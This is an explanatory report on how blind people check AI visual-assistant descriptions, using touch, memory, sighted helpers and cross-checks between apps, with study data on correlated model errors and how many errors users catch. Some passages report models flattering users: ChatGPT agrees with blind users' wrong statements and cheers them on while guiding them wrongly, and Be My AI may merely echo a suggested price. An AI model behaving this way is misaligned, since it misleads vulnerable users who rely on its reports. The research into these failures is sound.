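Knowing how an app usually behaves helps a user decide which answers to doubt. To check those answers, the user needs evidence from outside the AI, such as the feel of a package or a sighted person's answer.

A check can reveal a mistake only if its result would be different when the description is wrong. Shaking a milk carton can show that it's nearly empty, but it can't show whether the AI misread the expiry date, because the carton sounds the same whether the milk expires today or next week.

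### Touch and sound

In a study by Alharbi and colleagues, an app described one participant's package as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar". The participant recognized it by touch as a three-pack of corn on the cob because it was wrapped in cellophane like supermarket meat. Another participant could "kind of tell" cans of beans, corn, green beans and tomatoes apart by shaking them and listening.

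Both checks depend on having handled the product before. One participant described a "muscle memory" of packages and bottles they had used. Touch is therefore least useful for a new purchase or a gift, when a person is most likely to need an app. Alharbi and colleagues didn't test how often people identify a can correctly by its sound.

Users can often tell by touch or sound when an AI has misidentified the type of object, but these checks help much less with different products in identical containers. Opening a jar and smelling it would distinguish garlic powder from turmeric, but a shopper can't do that in a store, and smell wouldn't distinguish ordinary pasta from gluten-free.

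Users can check a garment's colour by touch if they recognize the garment and remember its colour. One participant recognized a lavender shirt this way, which Seeing AI had called light blue. Others recognized their clothes by a distinctive feature such as a logo. The method can't reveal a stain, and it fails if the user owns the same shirt in two colours or has never owned the garment. When shopping for clothes, one of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed combined Seeing AI's descriptions with information from merchants' labels, because she liked to have "at least 2 different sources".

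Blind people can't check ordinary print by touch, just as they can't check colour, so some label their things in advance with braille stickers. A sticker lets them check an app's answer by touch months later, as long as whoever made the sticker read the original label correctly and nobody has since refilled the container with something else.

Users can't check a description by touch when it is of a picture on a phone or something out of reach. The 2021 study *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* describes a prototype that told blind wearers about people nearby. One wearer knew a lab member's voice and could use it to confirm the system's answer when it named that person. Another suspected a mistake in a hallway but didn't know whether more people had been there. Hearing nobody doesn't confirm that a hallway is empty. A third wearer said that unless somebody else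 was there to say whether the system was right, "I had to depend on it."

### Known facts

The participant could easily reject Seeing AI's mistaken description of the T-shirt with an Apsara, a Cambodian dancer, because they owned only a few shirts with pictures and knew them all.

This check depended on the participant knowing every shirt they owned. If they had owned even one with a dog on it, the wrong answer would have seemed plausible, and they might have worn the wrong shirt. Users can catch wrong answers that contradict what they know, but they are much less likely to catch those that fit.

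What users already know can also reveal errors in details they can't check by touch. Another participant, looking for a particular setting on a grill, asked Be My AI to describe the buttons. The participant already had a sense of the layout and could tell that Be My AI had put some of the buttons in the wrong order. They couldn't get a second reading from Seeing AI, which reads text, because the buttons were marked with symbols.

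A user's knowledge can be out of date, for example because a manufacturer has changed a recipe or a relative has moved the salt. If the app contradicts what the user remembers, that is a reason to check further, but it doesn't prove the app is wrong.

Some users restrict the apps to tasks where they already know enough to check the description. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants mostly used them in low-risk situations, often where they already had the information. An accessibility engineer interviewed by Tang and colleagues used AI to check clients' screenshots because he knew what to expect in them, such as a highlight or pointer marking the code in question. Users who are this cautious miss much of what the apps could offer.

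### Trying the answer out

A participant who worked in a school asked Be My AI to read the extension number on their office phone, so that their family could reach them in an emergency. They dialled the number to check it. Their own phone would have rung if the number had been right, but the call went to the school counsellor.

This is a strong check because a single wrong digit changes the result, and it catches errors that sound plausible and can't be felt. It also tests the number for the participant's intended use. But it did not show which digit was wrong or supply the correct extension.

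Users can check a phone extension by dialling it, since a wrong number causes only brief embarrassment. Testing a description of a medicine dose or a food allergen by acting on it would be reckless, because an error could cause the harm the user wants to avoid. Acting on a description is also less informative when the outcome is vague. If pasta comes out slightly soft, the app may have misread the cooking time, or the cook may have lost track of it.

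It is often best to check just before doing something that can't be undone. Seeing AI misidentified a package of macaroni and cheese as a hot pie for one participant in Tang and colleagues' study. He had almost put it in the microwave when he noticed the mistake. "I'm glad I checked," he told the researchers, adding, "You have to kind of trust your instinct."

### Searching the web

One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study sometimes got a brand name from Seeing AI that they had never heard of and didn't remember buying. They would search for it online to find out whether the brand existed and made that kind of product.

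A search like this can expose garbled or invented names, but it can't confirm that the brand is the one on the package. If the app has misread one real brand as another, the search will find a real company and its products, and the user may become more confident in a wrong answer. The check therefore worked better for older text recognition, which misspelled names, than it does for multimodal models, which tend to produce real ones.

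Searching is more useful once the user is sure what the product is. The maker's website may list the cooking time or ingredients, and that information doesn't depend on the user's photo. The website won't give the expiry date, which differs between packages, or what a pharmacist printed for one patient. Searching also takes effort with a screen reader. One of Tang and colleagues' participants said he had to make a lot of judgments about whether each result was reliable and interesting.

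### Asking a sighted person

Many requests for help are casual. The participant who doubted that there was a vending machine in the staff room waited until some teachers had finished talking, then asked them. Another, still sceptical about the shirt colour an app had given, sometimes asked the driver from paratransit, a transport service for people with disabilities. Asking took little effort because a sighted person was already there.

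For more important tasks, participants planned ahead. One said they would look for sighted help if something seemed wrong "and it's something important". Another used an app to read the amount due on a utility bill, but first asked their father exactly where to point the camera. The amount is always in the same place on the page, so the participant could aim at it without showing the app the account number, and could reuse their father's advice until the company changed the layout.

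People also choose whom to ask. One of Tang and colleagues' participants asked her mother about colours, her father about cars and an artist friend about art. Another valued his sister's explanations because she knew what he could see and which animals he had touched. To explain an animal's size, she might compare it with the cat they grew up with or a cousin's 140-pound pig.

When no suitable person is nearby, users can reach one through an app. Of the 26 people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed, 22 used Be My Eyes to reach volunteers, and 16 used Aira, a paid service with trained agents. A person on a live call can help with many things that touch can't, including colour, print and pictures on a screen. The user can also ask them questions. One participant said that if a person called something blue, they could ask whether it was dark or light blue. Another pointed a phone at a computer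 screen so an Aira agent could read out a password. The agent told them to move left, right or closer until the password was in view.

Services differ in how users can get a person to check the AI's answer. When Tang and colleagues published their study in April 2025, Be My AI users had to start a separate call to get a volunteer's opinion. Aira's Access AI let users share the conversation with a human agent, who could add to the description.

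Sharing the AI conversation with a helper saves the user from explaining everything again, but it may make the second opinion less independent. Tang and colleagues heard about an AI description that said a person's hands were on a braille book, and an Aira agent agreed. When the description was shared with a group, it turned out to be misleading, because the object looked more like a sheet of candy buttons (rows of small sugar dots on paper). The agent may have made the same mistake unaided, since the two look alike, but a helper who has already read "braille book" may be more likely to see one. Users can guard against this by asking "What is this person touching?" before they mention the AI's answer.

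### What sighted help costs

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) found that many blind participants preferred to judge photos and find errors on their own. They used context, any remaining vision, repeated attempts and other AI apps more often than sighted help.

Users don't always call a remote helper, partly because reaching a volunteer or agent can take a while and they then have to explain the problem to a stranger. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants were reluctant to do this after putting effort into questioning the AI. Many called a remote helper only when the benefit was clear, for example to find one piece of information in a large space. One participant used both, first listening to Be My AI describe everything at his screen reader's fast speech rate and saving a specific question for a volunteer.

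Aira's agents cost money, which makes them a poor choice for small checks such as the colour of a sock. Volunteers are free, but users have little control over who answers. One of Tang and colleagues' participants complained that people made assumptions based on her age and described everything when she wanted only a small detail. Others said that sighted people can feel anxious about helping a blind person. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which poor or inconvenient help left blind people feeling less independent and less in control.

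Asking a person can feel less awkward than asking a phone, however. One participant said she would feel strange asking her phone what a drink was when people around her could tell her.

A live call can also show a stranger private things that the user may not know are in view, such as a bank letter lying beside the packet they want to identify. Stangl and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 blind people about privacy in visual assistance, and participants wanted a real-time record of who was handling their images and why. *BubbleCam* (2024) tested a tool that hides anything beyond a chosen distance during a call with a remote helper. Of the 24 people who tried it, 22 appreciated the added privacy, but the tool wouldn't hide a letter lying right next to the packet.

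Sighted people make mistakes too. In *Stop looking at the map… Start looking through the camera*, Corona, who is blind, describes calling Aira after midnight for directions on a route Corona had already walked several times. The agent kept referring to a map on a computer, and the directions didn't match the surroundings. Corona, a roommate and a guide dog circled and backtracked. Corona acknowledges that it was dark and businesses were hard to identify, but the roommate was walking alongside and trying to describe the surroundings.

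In-person helpers can be just as unreliable. *Just Let the Cane Hit It*, a study of how blind and sighted people think about navigation, found that sighted companions confused left and right and seemed to guess at distances. One blind participant had learned to ask three people for directions, because people were too polite to admit they didn't know.

When a sighted person and an AI disagree, the AI may be right. Two participants in Tang and colleagues' study said that AI could pick up details sighted people often overlook, such as a small mark on a wall or a blurred bird in a photo of an airplane. A person has the advantage when the answer depends on knowing the user or handling the object. If the disagreement is about a small detail in a busy picture, it makes sense to ask the person to look at that spot again.

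### Checking what an AI has hidden

Some tools use AI to find private details in an image and blur or cover them before anyone else sees it. These tools can leave a bank card visible or cover the label the user wanted a volunteer to read. *Obfuscation in Visual Description Services* (2022) stressed the need for safeguards when such errors occur.

Most of the checks that work on ordinary descriptions fail when a user wants to know whether a picture still shows something private, such as a bank card. The user can't check this by feeling the card on the table. A sighted person can check, but will see the card if it isn't hidden, so the user has to ask someone they would trust with it anyway.

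*Trying to Piece It Together* (Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) explored whether short spoken descriptions could help. The team first interviewed 26 blind people and introduced two ways of hiding content. "Focus mode" hides everything except one object, and "background mode" hides only one object. The researchers then held seven focus groups with 16 blind participants, who heard recordings of an imaginary tool describing objects by colour, size or distance.

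Most participants did not find descriptions of colour, measurements or distance useful for detecting errors. Colour was the least popular, especially among people born blind, who had no experience of it. Measurements alone were not much better, since a passport and a paperback can be the same size. The distance described depended on where the camera was.

Participants preferred the tool to name each object and mention distinctive features, such as a logo or some of the text. They also wanted it to describe several surrounding objects, so they could compare the description with what they knew about the room. The same check exposed the Apsara error. If the tool reports that it has hidden a playing card on a desk where the user keeps none, the user has good reason to suspect that it misidentified another object. A description such as "a small red rectangle" would give the user much less to check.

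The recordings were fictional, and participants judged whether the descriptions would help. The study therefore shows what information blind people want, but not how many errors they would catch with it. A tool that names objects could also repeat its original mistake plausibly, for example by calling a bank statement a phone bill when both are on the desk.

Participants also wanted to know how the hiding worked, what data the tool collected and where it was likely to fail. If something went wrong, they preferred help from a person over a chatbot. They thought the user should decide what is private, and they strongly rejected automatic prompts urging them to hide things, which they felt could become coercive.

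### When is a check worth the trouble?

Nobody can check every answer. Whether to check one depends partly on the consequences if it is wrong, which can be social as well as physical. In *Embracing Errors*, Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues (2017) studied how blind people respond to errors by indoor navigation aids. Participants could accept errors that carried little risk, but not those that could lead to social stigma, such as confusing the men's and women's bathrooms. To reduce that risk, they would ask sighted people or use their own mobility skills.

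Some errors are embarrassing but physically harmless, such as walking into the wrong bathroom in front of strangers. According to Hong and Kacorri, the 2017 research found that people could manage navigation errors in familiar places but had more trouble with errors that embarrassed them in front of bystanders. A companion survey, *Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016), asked 41 blind people how acceptable they would find three types of navigation error. Their answers also varied with the type of error and the social and physical setting. Participants were judging imagined errors, and people may react differently to real ones.

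Embarrassment can also discourage people from checking. *Touvigation* (2026) tested a system that guides blind people to objects in unfamiliar rooms. Four participants said they felt exposed when searching in front of others, because "groping around" or touching the wrong thing could look awkward. In a crowded shop, a user may therefore accept a doubtful answer that they would check by touch at home.

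Roughly, a check is worth making when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort it takes. That harm depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely the check is to reveal the error, and how bad the consequences would be. Dialling the extension was clearly worthwhile, because numbers are a common source of error, the call would expose almost any wrong digit, and the family might need the number in an emergency. Asking a driver about a shirt is worthwhile mainly because it takes so little effort. Searching online for a drug's brand name does little to confirm the dose on a particular bottle, however serious a wrong dose would be.

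Tang and colleagues call their interviewees' broader attitude "everyday uncertainty". The interviewees were sceptical of AI, human helpers and information in general, and they often aimed for an answer that was "good enough" for the moment. What counted as good enough depended on the task, the time available, the effort of checking and whether they could recover from a mistake. One participant asked ChatGPT to explain American football and didn't mind if some of the explanation was wrong, because he was only curious. Others would "never" use these tools for anything important.

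Users can also accept an answer as good enough for now and check it later. The blind member of the research team wanted to understand the parts of a roof before talking to a repair person. He asked ChatGPT about them and tested his understanding by comparing the eaves to the edge of a hat. ChatGPT replied that this was a good description. He still treated what he had learned as provisional, and refined it several days later when he spoke to the repair person. He lost nothing by waiting because he hadn't yet agreed to any work, but a user checking a dose of medicine due that night couldn't wait.

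These interviews show how people choose what to check, but not how often they choose wrongly. Many users start checking only when something feels off. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants looked for sighted help when an important answer seemed suspicious, but a plausible wrong number may never seem suspicious. When the stakes are high, as with medicines, allergens and legal forms, it is safer to get the answer confirmed even when it sounds right.

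## What can comparing several apps, models or photos show?

When a blind user can't settle a doubt by touch or memory and no sighted person is free, they can still get another AI answer. Many of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed used other apps besides Seeing AI: 13 used TapTapSee, ten used the text-recognition app KNFB Reader and nine used Envision. Some of them checked an answer by getting a second one and listening for differences.

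### Ways to get a second answer

One participant skimmed letters from college with Seeing AI and also put them through a portable scanner. An older device like this can be a useful check on a phone app because it fails for different reasons. A scanner that keeps the page flat and captures all of it avoids the blur and bad framing of a hand-held photo. However, it can't read a tin, and both devices may jumble a table in a letter.

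Users can also check one mode of an app against another. When one participant tried to read a paper with Seeing AI's Document mode, it gave the message "No image visible". They switched to Short Text mode, which found text, so the page wasn't blank. But Short Text works poorly for long documents, because it starts again from the top whenever the camera moves.

Seeing AI's product mode is a more independent check on a label, because it looks up a barcode instead of reading the printed words. It can tell apart two tins that look and feel the same. But the user has to find the barcode, and the app has to recognize the product. One participant described spending about six minutes finding the barcode on something from a Mexican grocery, and then hearing that Seeing AI could not recognize it. A product barcode also can't confirm a dose that a pharmacist printed for one patient.

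A new photo helps most when the first one didn't clearly show what the user wanted to know. For *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 Be My AI conversations from 11 blind people, 55 in a lab and 363 during ten days of everyday use. The participants used versions 6.0 to 6.3 of the app. When the information a participant needed was missing from the photo or unreadable, sending more photos solved the problem in 66% of cases. This is probably the University of Maryland study that Mirchandani reported on in October 2026.

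The remaining cases could take a lot of effort. One participant asked Be My AI how to improve a photo of a bottle, tried many angles and distances, and still couldn't get a clear picture. Another took three photos of a razor's box without capturing the instructions, then gave up.

One participant told Be My AI that her next photo would show her hand touching a bottle, and asked whether to move left, right, up or down. She knew where her hand was, so she could follow directions that started from it. Participants found Be My AI's usual directions, such as "top left of the image", harder to act on.

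The easiest option is to ask the same model the same question again. Chen and colleagues explain that a multimodal model can give different answers to the same photo and question because it chooses words with some randomness. Rewording the question can also change the answer. Google's Gemini said "the clothes don't really match" when asked "Do they match?" about an outfit, but called the same outfit "a fairly standard casual combination" when asked "Do they go well with each other?" A user who asked only once would have had no reason to suspect that Gemini could give a different answer.

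Comparing answers takes time. Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Instructions* that blind people working from product manuals combined three or more AI apps to cross-check the answers. They took three to four times as long as sighted people on their tasks, though the manuals themselves probably caused some of the delay.

Comparing answers by ear also strains the memory. In the everyday conversations that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues collected, participants typically entered about 10 words and got about 160 back. Be My AI didn't let them send a question with the first photo, so they had to hear a general description before asking about the detail they wanted. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study wanted to save and combine Be My AI's answers to compare them later. A narrow question such as "What is the strength in milligrams?" produces answers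 short enough to remember.

### Clock or hat?

One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study photographed a room to learn what was in it. TapTapSee and Seeing AI gave conflicting descriptions, one mentioning a clock and the other a hat, and the participant wondered, "Is it even really one of those things?"

The object could have been a clock, a hat or neither. The room could also have contained both, with each app naming only one. The participant could tell from the disagreement that at least one answer was wrong or incomplete, but not which. To find out, they would have needed another check, such as taking a closer photo or touching the object.

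A third app might have broken the tie, but a majority can be wrong too. A vote among the four models that misidentified the Sprite Zero would have resulted in Pepsi.

Comparing answers can reveal an omission even when neither answer is false. If one app leaves out a medicine bottle's alcohol warning, another may mention it. But if both leave it out, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

A second app may also be unable to check the first one's description, as with the grill whose button symbols Seeing AI wasn't designed to read. If a text-recognition app finds no text on such a panel, that isn't evidence against the other app's description, because the text-recognition app couldn't have identified the symbols anyway.

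### What does agreement prove?

Agreement between two apps is reassuring only to the extent that they make different mistakes. As an invented example, suppose App A and App B each get 20% of questions wrong, and a user asks both the same 1,000 questions.

If the apps' errors are independent, App B is as likely to fail on a question that App A got wrong as on any other. It will fail on 20% of the 200 questions that App A got wrong, which is 40 questions. Suppose the apps give the same wrong answer to half of those.

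Suppose instead that the same things often mislead both apps. App B also fails on 60% of the questions App A gets wrong, or 120 questions, and the apps give the same wrong answer to three-quarters of those.

| Illustrative result for 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both apps right | 640 | 720 |
| Only App A right | 160 | 80 |
| Only App B right | 160 | 80 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 20 | 30 |
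| Both wrong, with the same answer | 20 | 90 |
| App A's errors that disagreement exposes | 180 of 200 (90%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 20 of 660 (3%) | 90 of 810 (11%) |

Agreement still helps when errors are linked, since 11% of agreed answers would be wrong, compared with 20% of App A's answers alone. But one wrong answer in nine is far too many for medicine doses.

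The user cannot easily tell which column describes their two apps. Linked errors can even make the apps seem more dependable, because the apps then agree on 810 questions instead of 660.

Comparing apps also causes false alarms. If the two apps' errors are independent, they disagree on 340 questions, and App A is right on 160 of them. A user who rejected App A's answer whenever App B disagreed would reject a right answer in almost half of those cases.

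If the models were more accurate, answers that the apps agreed on would be more likely to be right, but comparing the apps would not catch a larger share of errors. If each app got only 5% of questions wrong and their errors were linked in the same way, about 2% of agreed answers would be wrong. The comparison would still miss 45% of App A's errors.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

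AI models share many errors, at least on written questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have matched 33% of the time. On another set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the study compared 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

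Choosing models from different companies helped less than one might expect. On the first set of questions, after adjusting for accuracy, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company. On the second set, the difference was about seven points.

Accuracy mattered more on the first set. The researchers' figures imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. That is close to the three-quarters in the invented example. The most accurate models, which a sensible user would choose to compare, are also the most likely to give the same answer when both are wrong.

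Users sometimes have no way to guess that two models are linked. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

These results don't apply directly to photos. A question about a photo usually has many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so two models are less likely to match by chance. But a distorted digit could mislead every model in the same way. Kim and colleagues also measured how often models give the same answer when both are wrong, which doesn't show how often one model fails on questions that another got wrong.

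There is less evidence on image models, but it also suggests that different models make the same mistakes. Hildebrandt reports that most of the 13 models in the Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt test were weak at some of the same tasks, including reading braille from a photo and recognizing assistive devices. A second app may therefore repeat mistakes like Be My AI's description of a white cane as a "hiking pole".

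### Two apps, one model

Apps can share an error because they use the same model or closely related ones. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues list Seeing AI and Be My AI among the apps that use models like GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts pictures. Someone who compared scene descriptions from those two apps may have got both from the same model, or from two very similar ones.

Comparing two models can reveal little when they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's models, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers note that this fits with the vision model being based on the related language model. Users can't tell from an app's name or voice which model it uses, and the company can change the model without changing how the app looks or sounds.

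Users can reduce this problem by pairing different kinds of software. For example, if a thumb hides a word on a label, text recognition will often leave a gap, which would expose a word that a multimodal model had invented. This works less well for a misprinted or distorted digit, which both may misread.

### Two models, one bad photo

Even unrelated models can fail together if they get the same bad photo. Garg and colleagues' product test gives a rough idea of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on about 19% of all the photos but 28% of the poor-quality ones, and about 95% of GPT-4.1's failures were on poor-quality photos.

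Even if photo quality were the only link between the two models' errors, Gemini would be expected to fail on about 27% of the photos that GPT-4.1 got wrong, instead of 19%. The real overlap was probably larger, because some of the poor photos were much worse than others, and both models would tend to fail on the worst ones.

Taking a new photo for each app makes the answers more independent than sending the same photo to both. But if the answers differ, the user won't know whether the photo or the model caused the difference. Changing both the photo and the model is better for catching errors, while changing one at a time, for example by sending the same photo to a different model, is better for finding out why an answer was wrong.

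Two models can make the same mistake even when the photo is good, because they may not rely on what it shows. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT's Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* describes a case in which ChatGPT gave the typical ingredients of oregano instead of reading the label. Another model could easily do the same, since the typical ingredients are common knowledge. The two answers would match and be right for most jars, but both would miss an unusual additive that someone with an allergy needs to know about.

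### Asking the same AI to confirm

Many users ask the AI whether something is true. In the diary study, participants asked VisionPal 104 verification questions, such as whether an object was present or whether they were wearing a face mask properly. The app answered 68.3% of them correctly, somewhat better than its overall accuracy. This is a modest result, since such questions often need only a yes or no, and guessing would get about half of those right.

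The 68.3% shows that a confirmation can be wrong, but not how often "Are you sure?" would correct an earlier mistake, because most of these questions seem to have tested the user's own guess about a picture. One participant asked, "Is there any blue mold on the cheese?" VisionPal answered that none was visible, but a friend nearby confirmed that there was some. A "no" to a question like this is especially weak evidence, because a patch of mould may be small, faint or facing away from the camera.

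Asking again in the same chat has another weakness. VisionPal sent the model the photo and the entire conversation so far with each new message, so the input for the second answer included the first answer and any hint of what the user expected to hear.

In the Maryland study, Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed in a supermarket as $699.90. When the participant asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?", it gave the correct price. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model checked the photo again or just agreed with the participant's suggestion.

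The participant got the right price whether the model read the tag or only agreed, because the suggested price was right. If the tag had shown $89.99, a model that was only agreeing would still have confirmed $69.99. It is safer to ask, "What are the digits on the price tag?" in a new chat, preferably with a closer photo. A user who suspects that the model is only agreeing could also suggest a price they don't believe. If the model confirms that one too, its earlier confirmation is not evidence that the price is right.

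*Probing the Gaps* found that ChatGPT agreed with blind users' incorrect statements during live video conversations. It also encouraged them with phrases such as "You're almost there! Keep going!" while giving them wrong guidance, which could create a "false sense of security".

But models don't always change their answers when users disagree. Be My AI kept calling the white cane a "hiking pole", which surprised the participant, who was used to ChatGPT and said that ChatGPT "is not gonna argue with you". A model may agree with a user who is wrong or contradict one who is right, so its response doesn't reliably show whether the user is right.

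Some users ask several smaller questions instead. One of the Maryland participants asked Be My AI to describe different aspects of some dough to check whether it was ready. She called breaking a task down "the only way" to make sure an answer was completely correct. Smaller questions can bring out details that a general description omits, and contradictions between the answers can reveal a mistake. But a model that has misread the photo may give wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

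A long conversation can build confidence without adding much evidence. In the Maryland study, one group of 24 conversations, out of 363 everyday ones, typically lasted 10 or 11 rounds and had mixed results. Participants tended to keep going when the answers were reassuring or seemed accurate. One searched her fridge for ranch dressing over ten rounds until she found it. She could act on each answer and send a new photo, which kept adding information that ten rounds of questions about a single photo would not.

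Participants often caught Be My AI's errors by other means, when an answer contradicted something they knew or didn't work in practice. One asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and heard "February 2024". "I knew it couldn't be that old," she said. But a few participants accepted wrong answers about things that were hard for them to check, such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs.

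Errors like these also make the study's success rates hard to interpret. Participants considered 83% of conversations with short follow-up questions successful, but a user who accepts a wrong answer may count that conversation as a success.

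## How many errors do blind users catch?

The best available estimate is that blind users catch about half of the errors. It comes from a 2024 experiment in which Hong and Kacorri asked blind users to judge an app's answers one at a time, then checked each judgement against the photo. The experiment used an older kind of object recognition, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a current multimodal model.

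### Fifteen grocery items, twice each

The 12 participants were between 32 and 70 years old. Three were totally blind, five could perceive light, and four were legally blind, which in the United States includes people with some useful sight. They took part at home over a video call. The researchers sent each of them an iPhone with a test app called URCam, along with 15 grocery items: Coke, Diet Coke, two flavours of Lacroix sparkling water, two coffees, two dried herbs, Cheetos, Fritos, Lay's, baking soda, chewy bars, chicken broth and diced tomatoes.

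URCam ran InceptionV3, an image-recognition model from 2015. The researchers had trained it further on 3,375 photos that nine blind people had taken of the same products. URCam gave only a product name. If its confidence was too low, it said "Don't know", and the participant took more photos until it named a product.

Participants first learned which 15 items were in the set. They then picked up each item, photographed it, listened to the answer, and said whether it was right and how certain they were. After all 15, they went through the items again in a different order.

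URCam was right 76% of the time, and participants caught an average of 49% of its errors. Hong and Kacorri report averages per person, which work out to these totals:

| | Participant accepted the answer | Participant rejected the answer |
|---|---|---|
| URCam was right | 262 | 10 (false alarms) |
| URCam was wrong | 44 (missed errors) | 38 (caught errors) |

By these totals, participants caught 46% of the errors. The 49% figure is slightly higher because it averages each participant's rate. The researchers also counted seven trials as rejections because the participant couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

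Participants rarely rejected correct answers, and 38 of the 48 answers they rejected were wrong. About one in seven of the answers they accepted was also wrong, which is lower than the 23% error rate they would have had if they had accepted every answer.

Participants did no better in a second round, catching 46% of the errors compared with 51% in the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They decided faster, in 4.2 seconds on average instead of 6.8, but felt less certain, partly because URCam sometimes gave a different name for the same item. One participant said this made her "uncertain about trusting what it was telling me". People who use an app for months may learn how it tends to behave, which two rounds in one session can't show.

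### Why touch couldn't settle it

Touch helped participants catch errors when URCam confused products that feel different. One participant could easily tell when the app mixed up diced tomatoes and chicken broth, because the broth is more liquid. But a can of Coke has the same shape, texture and weight as a can of Diet Coke, and Hong and Kacorri think such pairs explain much of the low catch rate. Eleven of the 15 items had at least one similar product in the set. URCam had also been trained to name only those 15 products, so it couldn't make an obviously absurd mistake, such as calling a pair of boots food.

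Users can also catch an error by comparing the answers with what they know about a set of objects. URCam told one participant that both cans of Lacroix were apricot, but she knew that one was apricot and the other mango, so at least one answer had to be wrong. She noticed this only when she reached the second can, and the contradiction didn't tell her which can was which. In her own fridge, both cans might have been apricot, so the same answers might not have revealed an error.

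In some ways the test was easier than everyday use. Participants knew the 15 possible answers, and the researchers had asked them to look for errors. At least one used her remaining sight as well as touch, so people with no sight might catch fewer errors. In other ways the test was harder, since most kitchens don't contain so many near-identical products, and a bare product name gives the listener little to check. A multimodal model might add that the can is orange or that the label mentions caffeine, and these details can expose a mistake but can also be wrong.

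The sample was small and participants differed widely in how many errors they caught, so the true average for similar users doing the same task could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The estimate of "about half" also comes from only one app and one set of groceries. Still, the true figure would have to be much higher for unaided checking to be safe for medicines.

### What people did after "Don't know"

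URCam returned "Don't know" at least once in about eight of each person's 30 trials, typically twice in a row. In 119 of the 216 cases, participants then rotated the object to show another side. (The paper's table gives 119, but its text gives 116.) In 29 cases they moved the camera around the object instead, and in 23 they put the object somewhere else. They changed how they held it in 17 cases and adjusted the camera's distance in 11. In ten cases they tried again without changing anything.

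Rotating the object is a sensible first step, because the back of a packet may show only small print. None of the participants had expertise in machine learning, but they mostly changed things that affect a recognition model's output, such as the viewpoint and the background.

However, an answer that follows a "Don't know" can still be wrong. URCam's threshold was lenient enough that it could name a product with a confidence score of just 0.4 out of 1, as long as the remaining confidence wasn't spread over too many other products. Every wrong answer in the experiment had met this threshold. A user who has just heard "Don't know" twice may reasonably assume that the app would repeat it if its confidence were still low, but that assumption would sometimes be wrong.

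### How sure people felt

Participants' certainty was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. They were certain or very certain about 84% of the wrong answers they accepted and 90% of the right ones. About 14% of the answers they accepted with certainty were wrong, compared with roughly 21% of those they accepted with some doubt. They decided fastest when they felt very certain, in about four seconds instead of eight.

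Eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were difficult to identify, while three strongly agreed. Two of those three had noticed URCam giving inconsistent answers for the same item, and the third had trouble remembering all 15 products.

Interviews that Hong and Kacorri held before the test suggest where this confidence comes from. Participants discussed the apps they used regularly, most often Seeing AI. Counting each person's use of each app separately gives 20 cases. In nine of the 20, the person said they never verified the app's answers. In six, they said they had never come across a misrecognition. One Seeing AI user said, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it."

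In 16 of the 20 pairs, the person said they cared about misrecognitions. Some people still didn't verify answers because they thought mistakes were easy to hear, especially when the text stopped making sense, but text with a wrong flavour or number can make perfect sense. Participants also had different standards for what counted as an error. One said Seeing AI sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong, but he didn't consider that "wrong enough to call it wrong".

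Others were less confident that they could catch errors. A participant who used Seeing AI said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know." Another had learned from sighted people that her scanning app had made mistakes she had missed.

People remember only the errors they noticed, so someone who misses half may still feel that they catch nearly all. Blind users may also not count an AI's mistake if they blame themselves for it. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) describes a "self-blame bias" in which they attribute low-stakes errors to their own camera alignment or lighting.

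### Explaining away a wrong caption

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) found a similar gap between what people said about checking and what they did. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, they watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with captions from Microsoft's software. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned participants to expect wrong captions, and many captions came with a statement of the software's confidence.

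In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage in front of a crowd, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made sense of the caption by imagining the skateboarder as an older man. Another tweet linked to an article about gay people in Italy, with a picture of two statues of David. The caption described a person holding a tennis racquet, and a participant guessed that the tennis player might be gay.

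Users often reject descriptions that don't fit the setting, but these participants invented a story that made the description fit. The one who imagined the older skateboarder had said she only half trusted the captions and had her daughter confirm pictures before she shared them. Yet she told the researchers she would probably have shared this tweet, thinking the photo showed a skateboarder.

Even people who expected mistakes underestimated how large they could be. One said he would understand if an object described as a tennis racquet turned out to be a badminton racquet or a beach ball.

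MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether more cautious wording would make people more sceptical. In an online experiment, 100 people with visual impairments each read ten tweets with captions. One group's captions stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and another's stressed the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Two more groups saw similar statements in words instead of numbers.

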